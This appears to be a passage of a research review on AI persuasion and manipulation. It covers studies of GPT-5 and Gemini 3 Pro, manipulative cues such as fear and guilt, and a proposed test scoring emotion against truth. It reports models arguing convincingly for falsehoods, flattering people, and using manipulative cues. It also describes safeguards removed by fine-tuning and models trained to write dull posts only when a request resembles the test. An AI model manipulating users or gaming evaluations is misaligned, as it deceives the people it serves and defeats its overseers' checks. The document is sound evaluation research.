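The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap between true and false answers was smaller for GPT-5 (15 percentage points) than for the humans (32 points), but this difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that truth matters less when a model does the arguing.

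### Flattery

Jones and colleagues also used a model to label the advisors' tactics in each conversation. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. Tested on its own, it had an odds ratio of 1.55, so if advisors won over 60% of people without flattery, they would be expected to win over about 70% with it. Misleading statements had a similar ratio of 1.51. Appeals to authority were associated with less success, with a ratio of 0.56.

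A model might flatter people because they have started to agree with it, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore looked only at the model's first message and controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. The odds ratio for flattery rose to 2.49. This makes flattery a more likely cause, but only an experiment that randomly assigns it could show whether it is one.

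Flattery isn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, yet it still persuaded most people when it argued for a falsehood.

Flattery presumably works by making people feel good, so it is a kind of emotional tactic, but a very different one from the appeals to anger and fear that people usually worry about. Jones and colleagues had no labels for those appeals, so they could not compare them with flattery.

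### How an emotion score could miss a persuasive falsehood

These results support an argument against relying on emotion to identify dangerous messages. If models persuade by supplying many confident claims, and people often can't tell which are false, then a very persuasive falsehood could sound calm and well informed. Someone could write this about the bread, with an invented study:

"In a 12-week trial of 412 adults, those who ate refrigerated bread had liver enzyme levels 18% higher than those who ate fresh bread."

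The sentence contains no appeal to fear or guilt, so a test that counts such appeals, like Google DeepMind's, would probably miss it, but a fact-check would catch it. When models in Jones and colleagues' experiments argued for a wrong answer, they made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations. Only 1.4% of all conversations were labelled as misleading without containing a false statement, although the people checking these labels often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

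Two earlier results support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues found that adding emotion to fallacious arguments made them barely more convincing. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the AI-written COVID-19 falsehoods that a detector missed tended to be calmer and more official-sounding than those it caught.

This argument assumes that the persuasive conversations were calm, which nobody has shown. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, and a message can contain 20 claims and still be frightening. A fairly easy test would be to score the existing conversations for emotion, then check whether emotion predicts persuasion among conversations with similar numbers of claims.

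### Persuading someone is not the same as getting a post shared

Even if facts persuade better than emotion in a conversation, emotion could matter more for sharing. Participants in these experiments were paid to take part and often spent several minutes on one subject. Someone scrolling through X may give a post two seconds, and an alarming picture could make them stop. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with AI outside a study.

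A post is also more like a single message than a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Their study was smaller, so it may have missed a real difference.

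More importantly, none of these studies measured sharing, which can change independently of what they did measure. In McLoughlin and colleagues' experiment, outrageous headlines increased willingness to share without detectably changing how well people judged accuracy. Moral language may be another example. Tweets with more moral-emotional words get more retweets on average, but moral reframing made the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments less persuasive. Moral reframing isn't quite the same as moral-emotional wording, though, since it appeals to a person's values and need not express any emotion.

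The most convincing version of a falsehood may therefore not be the one that convinces the most people. Suppose that 1,000 people see each of two versions of the bread claim, with these invented results:

| | Calm version with invented study | Frightening version |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who believe it | 40% | 25% |
| Readers who share it | 10% | 20% |

If nobody could share the claim, as in a private chat with a model, the calm version would convince 400 people and the frightening one 250. Now suppose that each share reaches four new readers, who respond in the same way as the first 1,000. Each reader of the calm version then leads on average to 0.4 new readers, and each reader of the frightening version to 0.8. Using the cascade formula from earlier, the total numbers of readers are

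$$\frac{1{,}000}{1-0.4} \approx 1{,}667 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1{,}000}{1-0.8} = 5{,}000$$

The calm version now convinces about 667 people, and the frightening version convinces 1,250. A test that measured only belief after a conversation would rank the calm version as more dangerous. That ranking would be right for a chatbot but not for a social media post.

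## Google DeepMind's test of fear, guilt and other manipulative cues

Google DeepMind counted appeals to fear and guilt in a March 2026 study of its model Gemini 3 Pro. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues did so. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues (its propensity) and, separately, whether conversations with it changed what people believed and did (its efficacy). In conversations about public policy, telling the model to manipulate people made the cues more than three times as common but barely changed its efficacy.

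### Three subjects and three groups

The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes it as nine studies, since the researchers covered public policy, finance and health in each country. They randomly put each participant in one of three groups of similar size:

- The manipulation group chatted with a model that had instructions to win them over to one side and to use manipulative cues.
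- The persuasion group chatted with a model that had a side to argue for but no instruction to manipulate.
- The card group read short arguments for one side on cards and did not use AI.

The researchers didn't tell participants that the model would argue for one side. In the policy task, they asked people to learn about a proposal, such as a national minimum wage in India or high-speed rail in the UK. People in the finance task thought they were testing an investment platform, and divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in pounds or rupees) between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, people compared two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

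### Measuring belief and behaviour

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the chat or the cards. In the finance task, how they divided the money served as the rating. The researchers then used one of two yes-or-no measures, depending on each person's first rating.

If someone began neutral or on the side the model was arguing for, the researchers checked whether the belief had become much stronger, meaning that it had moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, a person who started at 60 had to reach 80. If someone began on the other side, the researchers checked whether that person had crossed the midpoint of 50.

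These cut-offs make the results easy to read but hide how far each person moved. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 counts as having changed sides, while someone who moves from 10 to 45 counts as unaffected.

The researchers also gave each person two chances to act on their view.

| Subject | Action that cost nothing | Action that cost money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Signing an anonymous petition | Donating part of a bonus to a campaign group |
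| Finance | Asking to speak to a financial adviser | Staking an extra bonus on the chosen investments |
| Health | Asking to speak to a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants believed their money was at stake. In the US, for example, they could donate any part of a $3 bonus in steps of 10%. Their choices are better evidence of behaviour than answers about what they would do.

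The petition always matched the person's final opinion, and a signature counted only if it was for the side that the model or the cards had supported. Signatures could therefore increase because more people ended up agreeing with that side, even if nobody had become more willing to sign.

### The eight cues

The researchers chose eight cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples below are invented.

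| Cue | Example | Emotional? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | "Every cold slice brings your children closer to liver failure." | Yes |
| Appeal to guilt | "A caring parent would have thrown that bread away." | Yes |
| Othering and maligning | "Bakers are greedy people who don't care who gets ill." | Often |
| Doubt in one's environment | "You can't believe what doctors or newspapers tell you about bread." | Not necessarily |
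| Doubt in one's perception | "You only think you feel well." | Not necessarily |
| False promise | "Stop chilling bread and you'll never have liver trouble." | Not necessarily |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone else on your street has stopped doing it." | Not necessarily |
| False urgency or scarcity | "You have to decide before breakfast tomorrow." | Not necessarily |

Only fear and guilt are defined in terms of a feeling, although the researchers did not sort the cues into emotional and unemotional ones. Anger is not on the list. The closest cue is othering, which could easily provoke outrage because it means attributing bad characteristics to a group or unfairly blaming it for a problem.

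Counting these cues is also different from counting emotional language. An appeal to fear qualifies only if it exaggerates a real danger or makes one up, so an accurate warning about a serious disease would not count, however frightening it was. A judge has to know how serious the danger really is to apply the definition properly.

### A language model as the judge

The study produced too many responses for people to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model to look for the cues. To check its accuracy, they took 499 responses from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 labels for them from paid workers, plus others from experts and their own team.

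On clear examples, the judge agreed with the experts 94.8% of the time, found 93.8% of the cues (its recall), and was right in 92.8% of the cases where it reported one (its precision).

The researchers then built a harder set, with no obvious negatives, from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each response, and against their labels the judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its precision to 69.9%. Part of the problem is that people disagree about these cases too. When experts labelled a small sample, their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the ordinary raters.

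The researchers take this as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable idea of manipulation than ordinary people have. But 0.15 is close to chance, so the comparison mostly shows that nobody agreed much about the borderline cases. The judge can probably detect a large difference between groups, but it is less reliable for deciding whether a particular sentence is manipulative.

### How often the model used the cues

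The researchers checked the judge only on conversations about public policy, so they counted cues only in those conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses in the manipulation group and 8.8% in the persuasion group. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues.

These figures are shares of responses, and a conversation has several responses. If each response had the same independent chance of containing a cue, about 84% of five-response conversations in the manipulation group would contain at least one, compared with 37% in the persuasion group. The real figures could well be lower, because a model that has used a cue once may be more likely to use it again with the same person.

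The instructions behind the 8.8% didn't mention manipulation, so the figure is better evidence about unprompted emotion than most studies of AI writing offer. Giving the model a side to argue seems to be enough to produce some of these tactics. The researchers also ran conversations in which another model played the participant, and included a version in which Gemini simply helped the user decide.

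| Gemini's instructions | Responses with a cue, real participants | Responses with a cue, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Help the user decide | – | 1.9% |
| Argue for one side | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Argue for one side and manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |

With simulated participants, giving the model a side made manipulative cues almost 12 times as common. False alarms by the judge are unlikely to explain much of that increase, because it flagged so few of the helpful responses. But the rates were much higher than with real people, which is a reason not to use simulated conversations to estimate what users would see. The researchers think simulated participants interact differently from real ones. The researchers could also push the model harder when no real person would read its answers.

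### Many more cues, but similar outcomes

The next table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a significant difference between the two AI groups.

| Outcome | Cards | Persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
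| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief much stronger | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief much stronger | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

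In the policy conversations, both AI groups changed their beliefs and signed the petition significantly more often than the card group. The two AI groups never differed significantly from each other, although one model used manipulative cues in nearly a third of its responses and the other in fewer than a tenth. The researchers conclude that more manipulative cues do not necessarily make manipulation more successful.

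"Not necessarily" is as strong as that conclusion should be. The manipulation group led the other AI group by about 3 percentage points in the share of people who changed sides on a policy, and a 95% interval would run from roughly −3 to 9. That rules out a very large benefit from the extra cues but not a useful one. Before rounding, the manipulation group was also ahead in all 12 rows of the table. The same people appear in several rows, so these are not 12 independent tests, but the pattern suggests that the instruction to manipulate may have helped a little.

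In the health task, the instruction to manipulate seems to have helped a lot. The share of people who changed sides rose from 41% to 55%. Since the researchers didn't count cues in that task, we can't tell whether fear or guilt was responsible. The instruction may have improved the conversation in other ways. Participants in the health persuasion group rated the model only 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 3.32 in the health manipulation group and more than 4.3 in both policy groups. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training made it stick closely to the information supplied about the supplements, which would make it repetitive. The instruction to manipulate could have made it stick less closely to that information.

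### Comparing subjects and countries

The researchers describe the AI as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, a ranking that depends partly on the cards it was compared with. The odds of a much stronger belief in the manipulation group were 4.76 times those in the card group for finance, but only 1.04 times for health. The model strengthened people's beliefs in 59% of the health cases and 49% of the finance cases. The odds ratio was much higher in finance because the finance cards strengthened beliefs in only 17% of cases. The health cards were written as enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews, which may have been more persuasive than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain some of the difference.

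The evidence on countries has a similar weakness. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers conclude that results from one region may not apply to another. But these comparisons combined the AI groups with the card group, so the differences could arise because people in India respond differently to AI, or only because they are more willing to donate or sign a petition whatever they have just read. Comparing the AI's advantage over the cards in each country would distinguish these explanations.

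### Less belief change after appeals to fear and guilt

The researchers also checked whether particular cues went with particular outcomes. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position or act on it. Othering and doubt in one's environment went the other way, with more belief change. (These are corrected results, because the team found an error in how it had filtered the data for an earlier version.)

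If the correlations reflect causes, they are bad news for the belief that fear makes AI persuasive.

But the correlations are weak evidence of causes, and they may be very small. If the analysis included everyone in the two AI policy groups, a correlation of 0.04 to 0.06 would be statistically significant, depending on the outcome. When two yes-or-no measures each split people evenly, a correlation of 0.06 corresponds to a difference of 6 percentage points. The researchers also tested several cues against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the results could be due to chance. They present this analysis as exploratory.

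The larger problem is that the model chose the cues during the conversation instead of having them randomly assigned, so it may have used appeals to fear when a person was already resisting. Suppose the model talks to 500 receptive people and 500 resistant ones. Receptive people change their minds 60% of the time and resistant people 20%, whether or not the model appeals to fear. It uses these appeals with 20% of the receptive people and 60% of the resistant ones.

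| | Receptive people who changed their minds | Resistant people who changed their minds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with fear | 60 of 100 | 60 of 300 | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Conversation without fear | 240 of 400 | 40 of 200 | 280 of 600 (47%) |

Appealing to fear seems to reduce persuasion by 17 percentage points, although it has no effect. Even if it raised everyone's chance of changing their mind by 5 points, only 35% of those who heard the appeal would change their minds, and it would still seem to reduce persuasion.

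Conversation length could create the same false impression. Someone who keeps objecting may have a longer conversation, which gives the model more chances to use any cue. Jones and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their analysis of flattery by looking only at the model's first message. The same check would be easy to run here.

The simulated conversations offer another way to test whether resistance leads Gemini to use fear, because the researchers told some simulated participants to accept the model's suggestions and others to resist them. If Gemini used fear much more often with the resistant ones, that would support the idea.

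The positive correlations could come from the choice of topic. One of the American policies was to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A model arguing for this policy would naturally say that people can't trust those broadcasters, which sounds like the cue "doubt in one's environment". If opinions about broadcasting are easier to change than opinions about health insurance, that cue will correlate with belief change even if it persuades nobody. Comparing conversations about the same policy would remove this problem.

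The comparison between the two AI groups is more trustworthy because the researchers assigned those instructions at random. Fear and guilt were among the most common cues in the manipulation group, so if they strongly put people off, that group should have been harder to persuade, but it wasn't. Either the two cues did little to reduce persuasion, or other changes in the model's behaviour offset their effect. To find out which, the researchers would need to have models make the same factual case with only fear, only guilt, only othering or none of them.

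### Process harm and outcome harm

The test counts cues even if they may not work, because earlier research by El-Sayed and colleagues distinguishes outcome harm from process harm. Outcome harm is what happens to people as a result of manipulation, such as losing money, becoming ill or voting on the basis of a lie. Process harm is the damage to a person's ability to make up her own mind when a model uses cues meant to bypass her reasoning.

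Suppose a model tells a mother that cold bread is killing her children. She panics briefly, looks it up and keeps using the fridge. She suffers no lasting outcome harm, but many people would say the model still wronged her. If it had instead given her a calm, invented statistic and she had believed it, it would have caused outcome harm without using any of the eight cues.

The researchers argue for measuring both manipulative cues and outcomes because one does not reliably predict the other. In policy conversations, counting only cues would make the manipulation group's model look far more dangerous, though it was at most slightly more persuasive. A test of outcomes alone would miss the difference in how the two models treated people, as well as cues that fail today but could work in a later model or on more vulnerable users.

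One could object that process harm is too vague to score. Experts and ordinary raters could not agree on the borderline cases, and a campaigner who appeals to guilt about a real injustice may be doing nothing wrong. The objection is weaker for fear and urgency than for guilt because of how the cues are defined. An appeal to fear counts only if the danger is exaggerated or invented, and urgency counts only if it is false, but any attempt to make someone feel she has acted badly can count as an appeal to guilt, even if she really has.

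### What the study leaves out

The researchers studied a model that talks to one person at a time. They explicitly excluded the use of models to write manipulative or deceptive content for influence campaigns, so they did not measure whether an appeal to fear helps a post spread. The closest thing to a public act in the study was signing the petition, which was anonymous. People who share a frightening post do so under their own names in front of their friends, which could make them more careful, or more eager if they want to warn those friends.

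The outcome measures also don't depend on whether the model told the truth. Reasonable people disagree about the policies, and the card group saw ordinary arguments from both sides. A participant could change her mind about high-speed rail without coming to believe anything false.

King adds that behaviour in a controlled laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind has released the materials so other researchers can repeat the study, and plans to extend the work to audio, video and images. Testing images would make the results easier to compare with the evidence from X, where most of the AI-generated falsehoods were pictures or videos.

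### Manipulation in Gemini's safety tests

Google DeepMind had already used a smaller version of the test to help decide whether Gemini 3 Pro was safe to release. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK, 421 of whom talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was told to persuade. The two models did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs or behaviour.

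This matches the pattern in the larger study, but the test is weaker. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 14 percentage points. A newer model could therefore have noticeably stronger manipulative effects than the last one, and the experiment could miss it.

Google DeepMind based its decision mainly on efficacy. Under its safety rules, a model reaches the "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation if it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach that level. Because manipulative cues had increased, the company promised further monitoring and looked for ways to reduce them. But a model that used fear constantly and persuaded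 nobody would not reach the level, so the rules cover outcome harm and leave process harm to other policies.

Later documents have changed little. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still calls the manipulation level "exploratory". It introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe risks in some other areas, such as chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's page for these safety reports listed only the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

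In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a February 2026 test by the research organisation FAR.AI, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade. The low rate of cues in the persuasion group therefore doesn't show that the model would refuse a request for a frightening message.

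## A proposed evaluation that scores emotion next to truth

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of models' claims, and Google DeepMind counted appeals to fear and guilt, but neither did both, and neither measured sharing. An evaluation that did all three could test whether emotional wording helps falsehoods more than truths, and whether the answer depends on which model wrote the text.

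### What FAR.AI's test measures

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test from FAR.AI, the research organisation that found Gemini 3 Pro so compliant. It measures whether a model tries to persuade at all. The researchers tell a model to persuade someone of a statement, and a second model plays a person who disagrees. Other models then label each message as an attempt, a refusal or neither. The 600 statements are split evenly into six groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, reducing human control over AI, and clear harms such as torture.

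GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful topics, although it refused every direct request to help with the same acts. Kowal and colleagues count attempts rather than successes because a message that fails with one person may work on another. It would also be unethical to test whether a model can talk real people into terrorism.

Newer models differ widely in how often they attempt persuasion on harmful topics. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted it on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so on about 90% at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one.

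A model's result doesn't depend on whether its arguments are true or how emotional they are. If one model defends a conspiracy theory with accurate facts and another with invented ones, each has made one attempt, and a calm message counts the same as a terrifying one.

### Developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI narrowed its main safety framework in April 2025 to the risks it considered most important (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It left out persuasion because it did not think the risk met its definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Another critic, who spoke to Fortune (2025), pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. An anonymous safety researcher found the decision reasonable, telling Fortune that persuasion was hard to test before release and vaguer than a risk such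 as biological weapons.

OpenAI does cover harmful manipulation in a separate document for Californian and European regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework has three risk tiers for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. OpenAI believes that monitoring how people use a released model may work better against influence campaigns than testing the model before release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated in July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for persuasion. It mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated the same month, summarizes the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which does cover harmful manipulation and includes a system of tiers.

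Google DeepMind (2025) added its manipulation threshold that September. The current version applies to changes in belief and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". That wording fits a chatbot, but not a post that a model writes once and thousands of people read. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because it expects society to have defences against large-scale manipulation and expects the harm to develop fairly slowly.

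### European rules

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI must always assess their most capable models for four risks. One is harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour" or beliefs. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) considers this description too abstract and wants the code to name specific threats, such as invented election stories and fake voice calls that discourage people from voting.

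Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, including subliminal techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's test, points out that both the code and the Act define manipulation mainly by its outcome. It adds that harm too small to matter for one person may still be large across a society. A false post that slightly misleads a million people could be an example.

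| Test or rules | What it measures or restricts | Truth scored? | Emotion scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's test | Attempts to persuade | Only through the choice of topics | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework | No set measure of manipulation | No | No |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No threshold for persuasion | No | No |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | Tiers for manipulation | Not mentioned in Anthropic's summary | Not mentioned in Anthropic's summary |
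| Google DeepMind's framework | Changes in belief and behaviour | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's test | Those changes and eight manipulative cues | Partly, through cues such as false promises | Fear and guilt |
| EU Code of Practice | The provider's own assessment of the risk | No required score | No required score |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Practices likely to cause significant harm | No required score | No required score |

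Google DeepMind's test comes closest to scoring both emotion and truth, but it handles truth mostly through instructions. Akbulut and colleagues told the model in the persuasion group not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. They did not report how often it did either anyway.

### Writing the messages

King contrasts good and bad persuasion with the example of a model that gives someone facts for a sound decision about her health and one that uses fear to push her into a harmful decision. The comparison leaves out a frightening message that is true and a calm one that is false. A test needs all four combinations to separate the effect of fear from the effect of falsehood.

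The researcher starts with pairs of true and false claims that are about equally serious. The claim about stale bread is a poor partner for the one about liver damage here, because a post that is terrified of stale bread is funny. A better partner is a true warning, such as "Cooked rice left out overnight can give you food poisoning." She then adds one of four sentences to each claim:

| Version | Added sentence |
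|---|---|
| Neutral | "I read about this yesterday." |
| Anger | "It makes me furious that I only found this out yesterday." |
| Fear | "I feel sick when I think about my children's dinners." |
| Joy | "What a happy excuse for a fresh batch every day!" |

The neutral version also gets an extra sentence, so adding a sentence can't by itself explain a difference in sharing. Chen and colleagues had no such comparison when they added emotion to fallacious arguments.

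To test a model, the researcher gives it the neutral posts and asks for angry, fearful and joyful versions. She should record refusals separately for each emotion and for true and false claims, because a model that refuses the most inflammatory requests would otherwise seem to write calmly. She should also request a post about each claim without specifying an emotion, to measure how much emotion the model adds by default.

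### Checking that the claim stays the same

When a model rewrites a claim to add emotion, it can easily change the claim. An angry version that begins "Bakers have hidden this for years" adds a second false claim, and readers may share the post because of that accusation. A fearful version that changes "damages the liver" to "destroys the liver" makes the original claim stronger.

At least two people who don't know the purpose of the study should therefore list the factual claims in each version. The researcher keeps a version only if their lists match those for the neutral post. The proportion she discards is also useful, because a model that can't make a post sound angry without inventing a culprit is adding false content as well as emotion. A fact-check of the original claim alone would miss that addition.

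### Asking the readers

Each reader should see only one version of any claim. Some readers, chosen at random, say whether they would share each post, and the others say whether they believe it. If one person answered both questions, thinking about accuracy could change her answer about sharing.

The researcher then asks what each reader felt, with a separate scale for each emotion. This question has to come last because asking it earlier could create the effect the test is meant to detect. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, students who rated their anger became more willing to share some headlines.

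Willingness to share is only a stated intention. A simulated feed with a working share button would be more realistic because readers could also scroll past. With either method, the false claims should be fairly harmless, and the researcher must correct them afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues accept a similar limit in their experiments because they consider causing real harm indefensible.

### The formula

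Let $p$ be the probability that a reader shares a post. For one emotion, the model is

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a + bF + cE + d(F \times E)$$

Here $F$ is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one, and $E$ is 1 for an emotionally charged version and 0 for a neutral one. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of sharing, or log-odds. Putting in the four combinations shows what each term does:

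| Post | Log-odds of sharing |
|---|---|
| True, neutral | $a$ |
| False, neutral | $a + b$ |
| True, charged | $a + c$ |
| False, charged | $a + b + c + d$ |

Adding emotion changes the log-odds by $c$ for a true claim and by $c + d$ for a false one, so $d$ measures how much more emotion helps falsehoods than truths.

Neither $b$ nor $c$ is enough to answer that question. A positive $b$ means people share the false claims more even in neutral wording, perhaps because those claims are more surprising. A positive $c$ means people share true claims more when the wording is emotional. If $c$ is positive and $d$ is zero, emotion multiplies the odds of sharing by the same amount for true and false claims.

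Using $d$ also makes the choice of claims matter less. If the rice warning is duller than the liver claim, $b$ absorbs the difference, because the dullness affects both the neutral and the charged version. But $d$ would still be misleading if fear suited one claim better than the other, so the researcher needs many pairs of claims. The full model should also allow for some claims being shared more often than others, and for some readers sharing more often than others.

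The researcher replaces $c$ and $d$ with a separate pair for each of three emotions, so that opposite effects of fear and anger can't cancel out.

### An invented example

Suppose two models write fearful versions of the same set of claims. All the percentages here are invented.

| Version | Readers who share true claims | Readers who share false claims | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
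| Fearful, by Model A | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| Fearful, by Model B | 20% | 24% | −4 points |

Both models make falsehoods spread further. Model A increases sharing of true claims by as many percentage points as false ones, so readers' discernment stays at 5 points. Model B increases sharing of only the false claims, and readers become more likely to share a falsehood than a truth.

Averaged over true and false claims, people share 22.5% of Model A's fearful posts and 22% of Model B's, so a researcher who didn't separate true claims from false ones would hardly notice the difference between the models.

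To calculate $d$ for Model B, she first converts the percentages into odds. For false claims, the odds rise from 15/85 to 24/76, an odds ratio of about 1.79. For true claims, they stay at 20/80, a ratio of 1. Then

$$d = \log\left(\frac{1.79}{1}\right) \approx 0.58$$

For Model A, the odds ratio is about 1.42 for false claims and 1.33 for true ones, so $d$ is $\log(1.42/1.33)$, or about 0.06. As in outcome A of the bread example, equal percentage-point gains give slightly different odds ratios, so the researcher should report the percentages along with $d$.

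In practice, she could not distinguish Model A's 0.06 from zero. With 1,000 independent answers for each kind of post, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.37 for Model A and from 0.27 to 0.90 for Model B. That many answers would be enough to identify a model like B, but she would need about 55,000 for each kind of post to have an 80% chance of detecting Model A's effect.

Testing three emotions with 1,000 answers per version takes 8,000 answers about sharing for the first model. Each further model in the same experiment takes 6,000, because it can reuse the neutral posts. Measuring belief takes the same number of answers again. This is affordable, but a much smaller test can easily miss an important effect. FAR.AI argues that this happened in Google DeepMind's safety test of Gemini 3 Pro. On one measure of belief change, the odds were more than twice those for Gemini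 2.5 Pro, but the test had too few participants for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Fear that the facts justify

Some true messages should be frightening. During a gas leak, "Get your children out now" is a better warning than a calm explanation of ventilation. An evaluation that penalized every appeal to fear would encourage weak warnings.

This is a good argument against penalising emotion in itself, but it doesn't apply to $d$. Suppose a model's fearful wording raises sharing of true warnings from 20% to 30% and leaves sharing of false ones at 15%. The model's $d$ is then about −0.54, which counts in its favour.

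A true warning can still frighten readers more than the risk justifies. The rice claim is accurate, but a message making it could leave readers thinking that one forgotten bowl will probably kill them. The researcher could check for this by asking readers how likely and how serious the harm is, then comparing their answers with experts' estimates.

### Disagreement about emotion

People often disagree about which emotion a text expresses, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study, so a score that depends on people's emotion labels will be unreliable. The proposed test mostly avoids this problem. The researcher compares posts by the emotion she requested, so no one has to agree on a label. Readers report their own reactions, so two readers can feel differently about the same post without either being mistaken.

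Interpreting the result still requires the readers' reports of their feelings. If $d$ for fear is close to zero, either fear gives falsehoods no advantage or the model's fearful posts did not frighten anyone. Without those reports, a model could score well just because it is bad at writing frightening posts.

Replacing the readers with a language model would be cheaper but risky. Kowal and colleagues asked models to persuade with different levels of force and had another model, the judge, estimate the level from the text. For GPT-4o's messages, the estimates were right 86% of the time on the simplest scale but only 2% of the time on a 100-level scale, where the judge gave some numbers, such as 85, far too often. The 2% may understate the judge's accuracy, since an estimate of 84 for a message at level 85 counts as wrong despite being close. Still, it is a reason not to trust a model's precise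 ratings of emotion, such as a fear score of 73 out of 100 for a post.

Even simple labels depend on which model is the judge. Five models labelled the same set of GPT-4o's conversations about clearly harmful topics, and the share counted as attempts to persuade ranged from 57% to 74%. A developer could make its model look safer just by changing the judge.

### Training a model to get a good score

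Developers may train models to do well on any published test, and $d$ is fairly easy to improve without making a model safer. Suppose Model A's developer makes the model's fearful posts more engaging, so that readers share 40% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Discernment rises from 5 to 10 points, and $d$ falls to about −0.09. Both scores look better, but twice as many people share the false claims as when the wording was neutral. This is the best reason to publish $d$ only alongside the percentage of readers who share false claims.

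A developer could also train a model to write dull posts only when a request resembles the test. Keeping the claims secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder. An independent organisation should run the test, since a developer that chooses the claims, the judge and the number of readers has many ways to get the result it wants.

A model that does well on the evaluation may do worse once people modify it. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4o's safeguards. Its refusal rates for the five kinds of clearly harmful topic fell from between 9% and 39% to 2% or less. If the developer plans to let customers fine-tune the model, the evaluation should therefore include a fine-tuned version.

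### Calm falsehoods

Any test that scores only emotion would miss the invented study of liver enzymes. The proposed test would catch some calm falsehoods, because it measures how many readers believe the neutral false posts. But it keeps the factual content the same in every version, so it can't measure how much more convincing a model becomes when it adds false facts.

The researcher could add a separate task in which the model may write anything to support the claim, and then fact-check every statement. She should exclude those posts from the calculation of $d$ because they differ in their claims as well as their emotion.

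### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit. How far a post spreads depends on who posts it, how many followers they have and how the platform ranks it, and a developer can't reproduce all of that before release. Monitoring can also reveal a campaign that nobody thought to test for.

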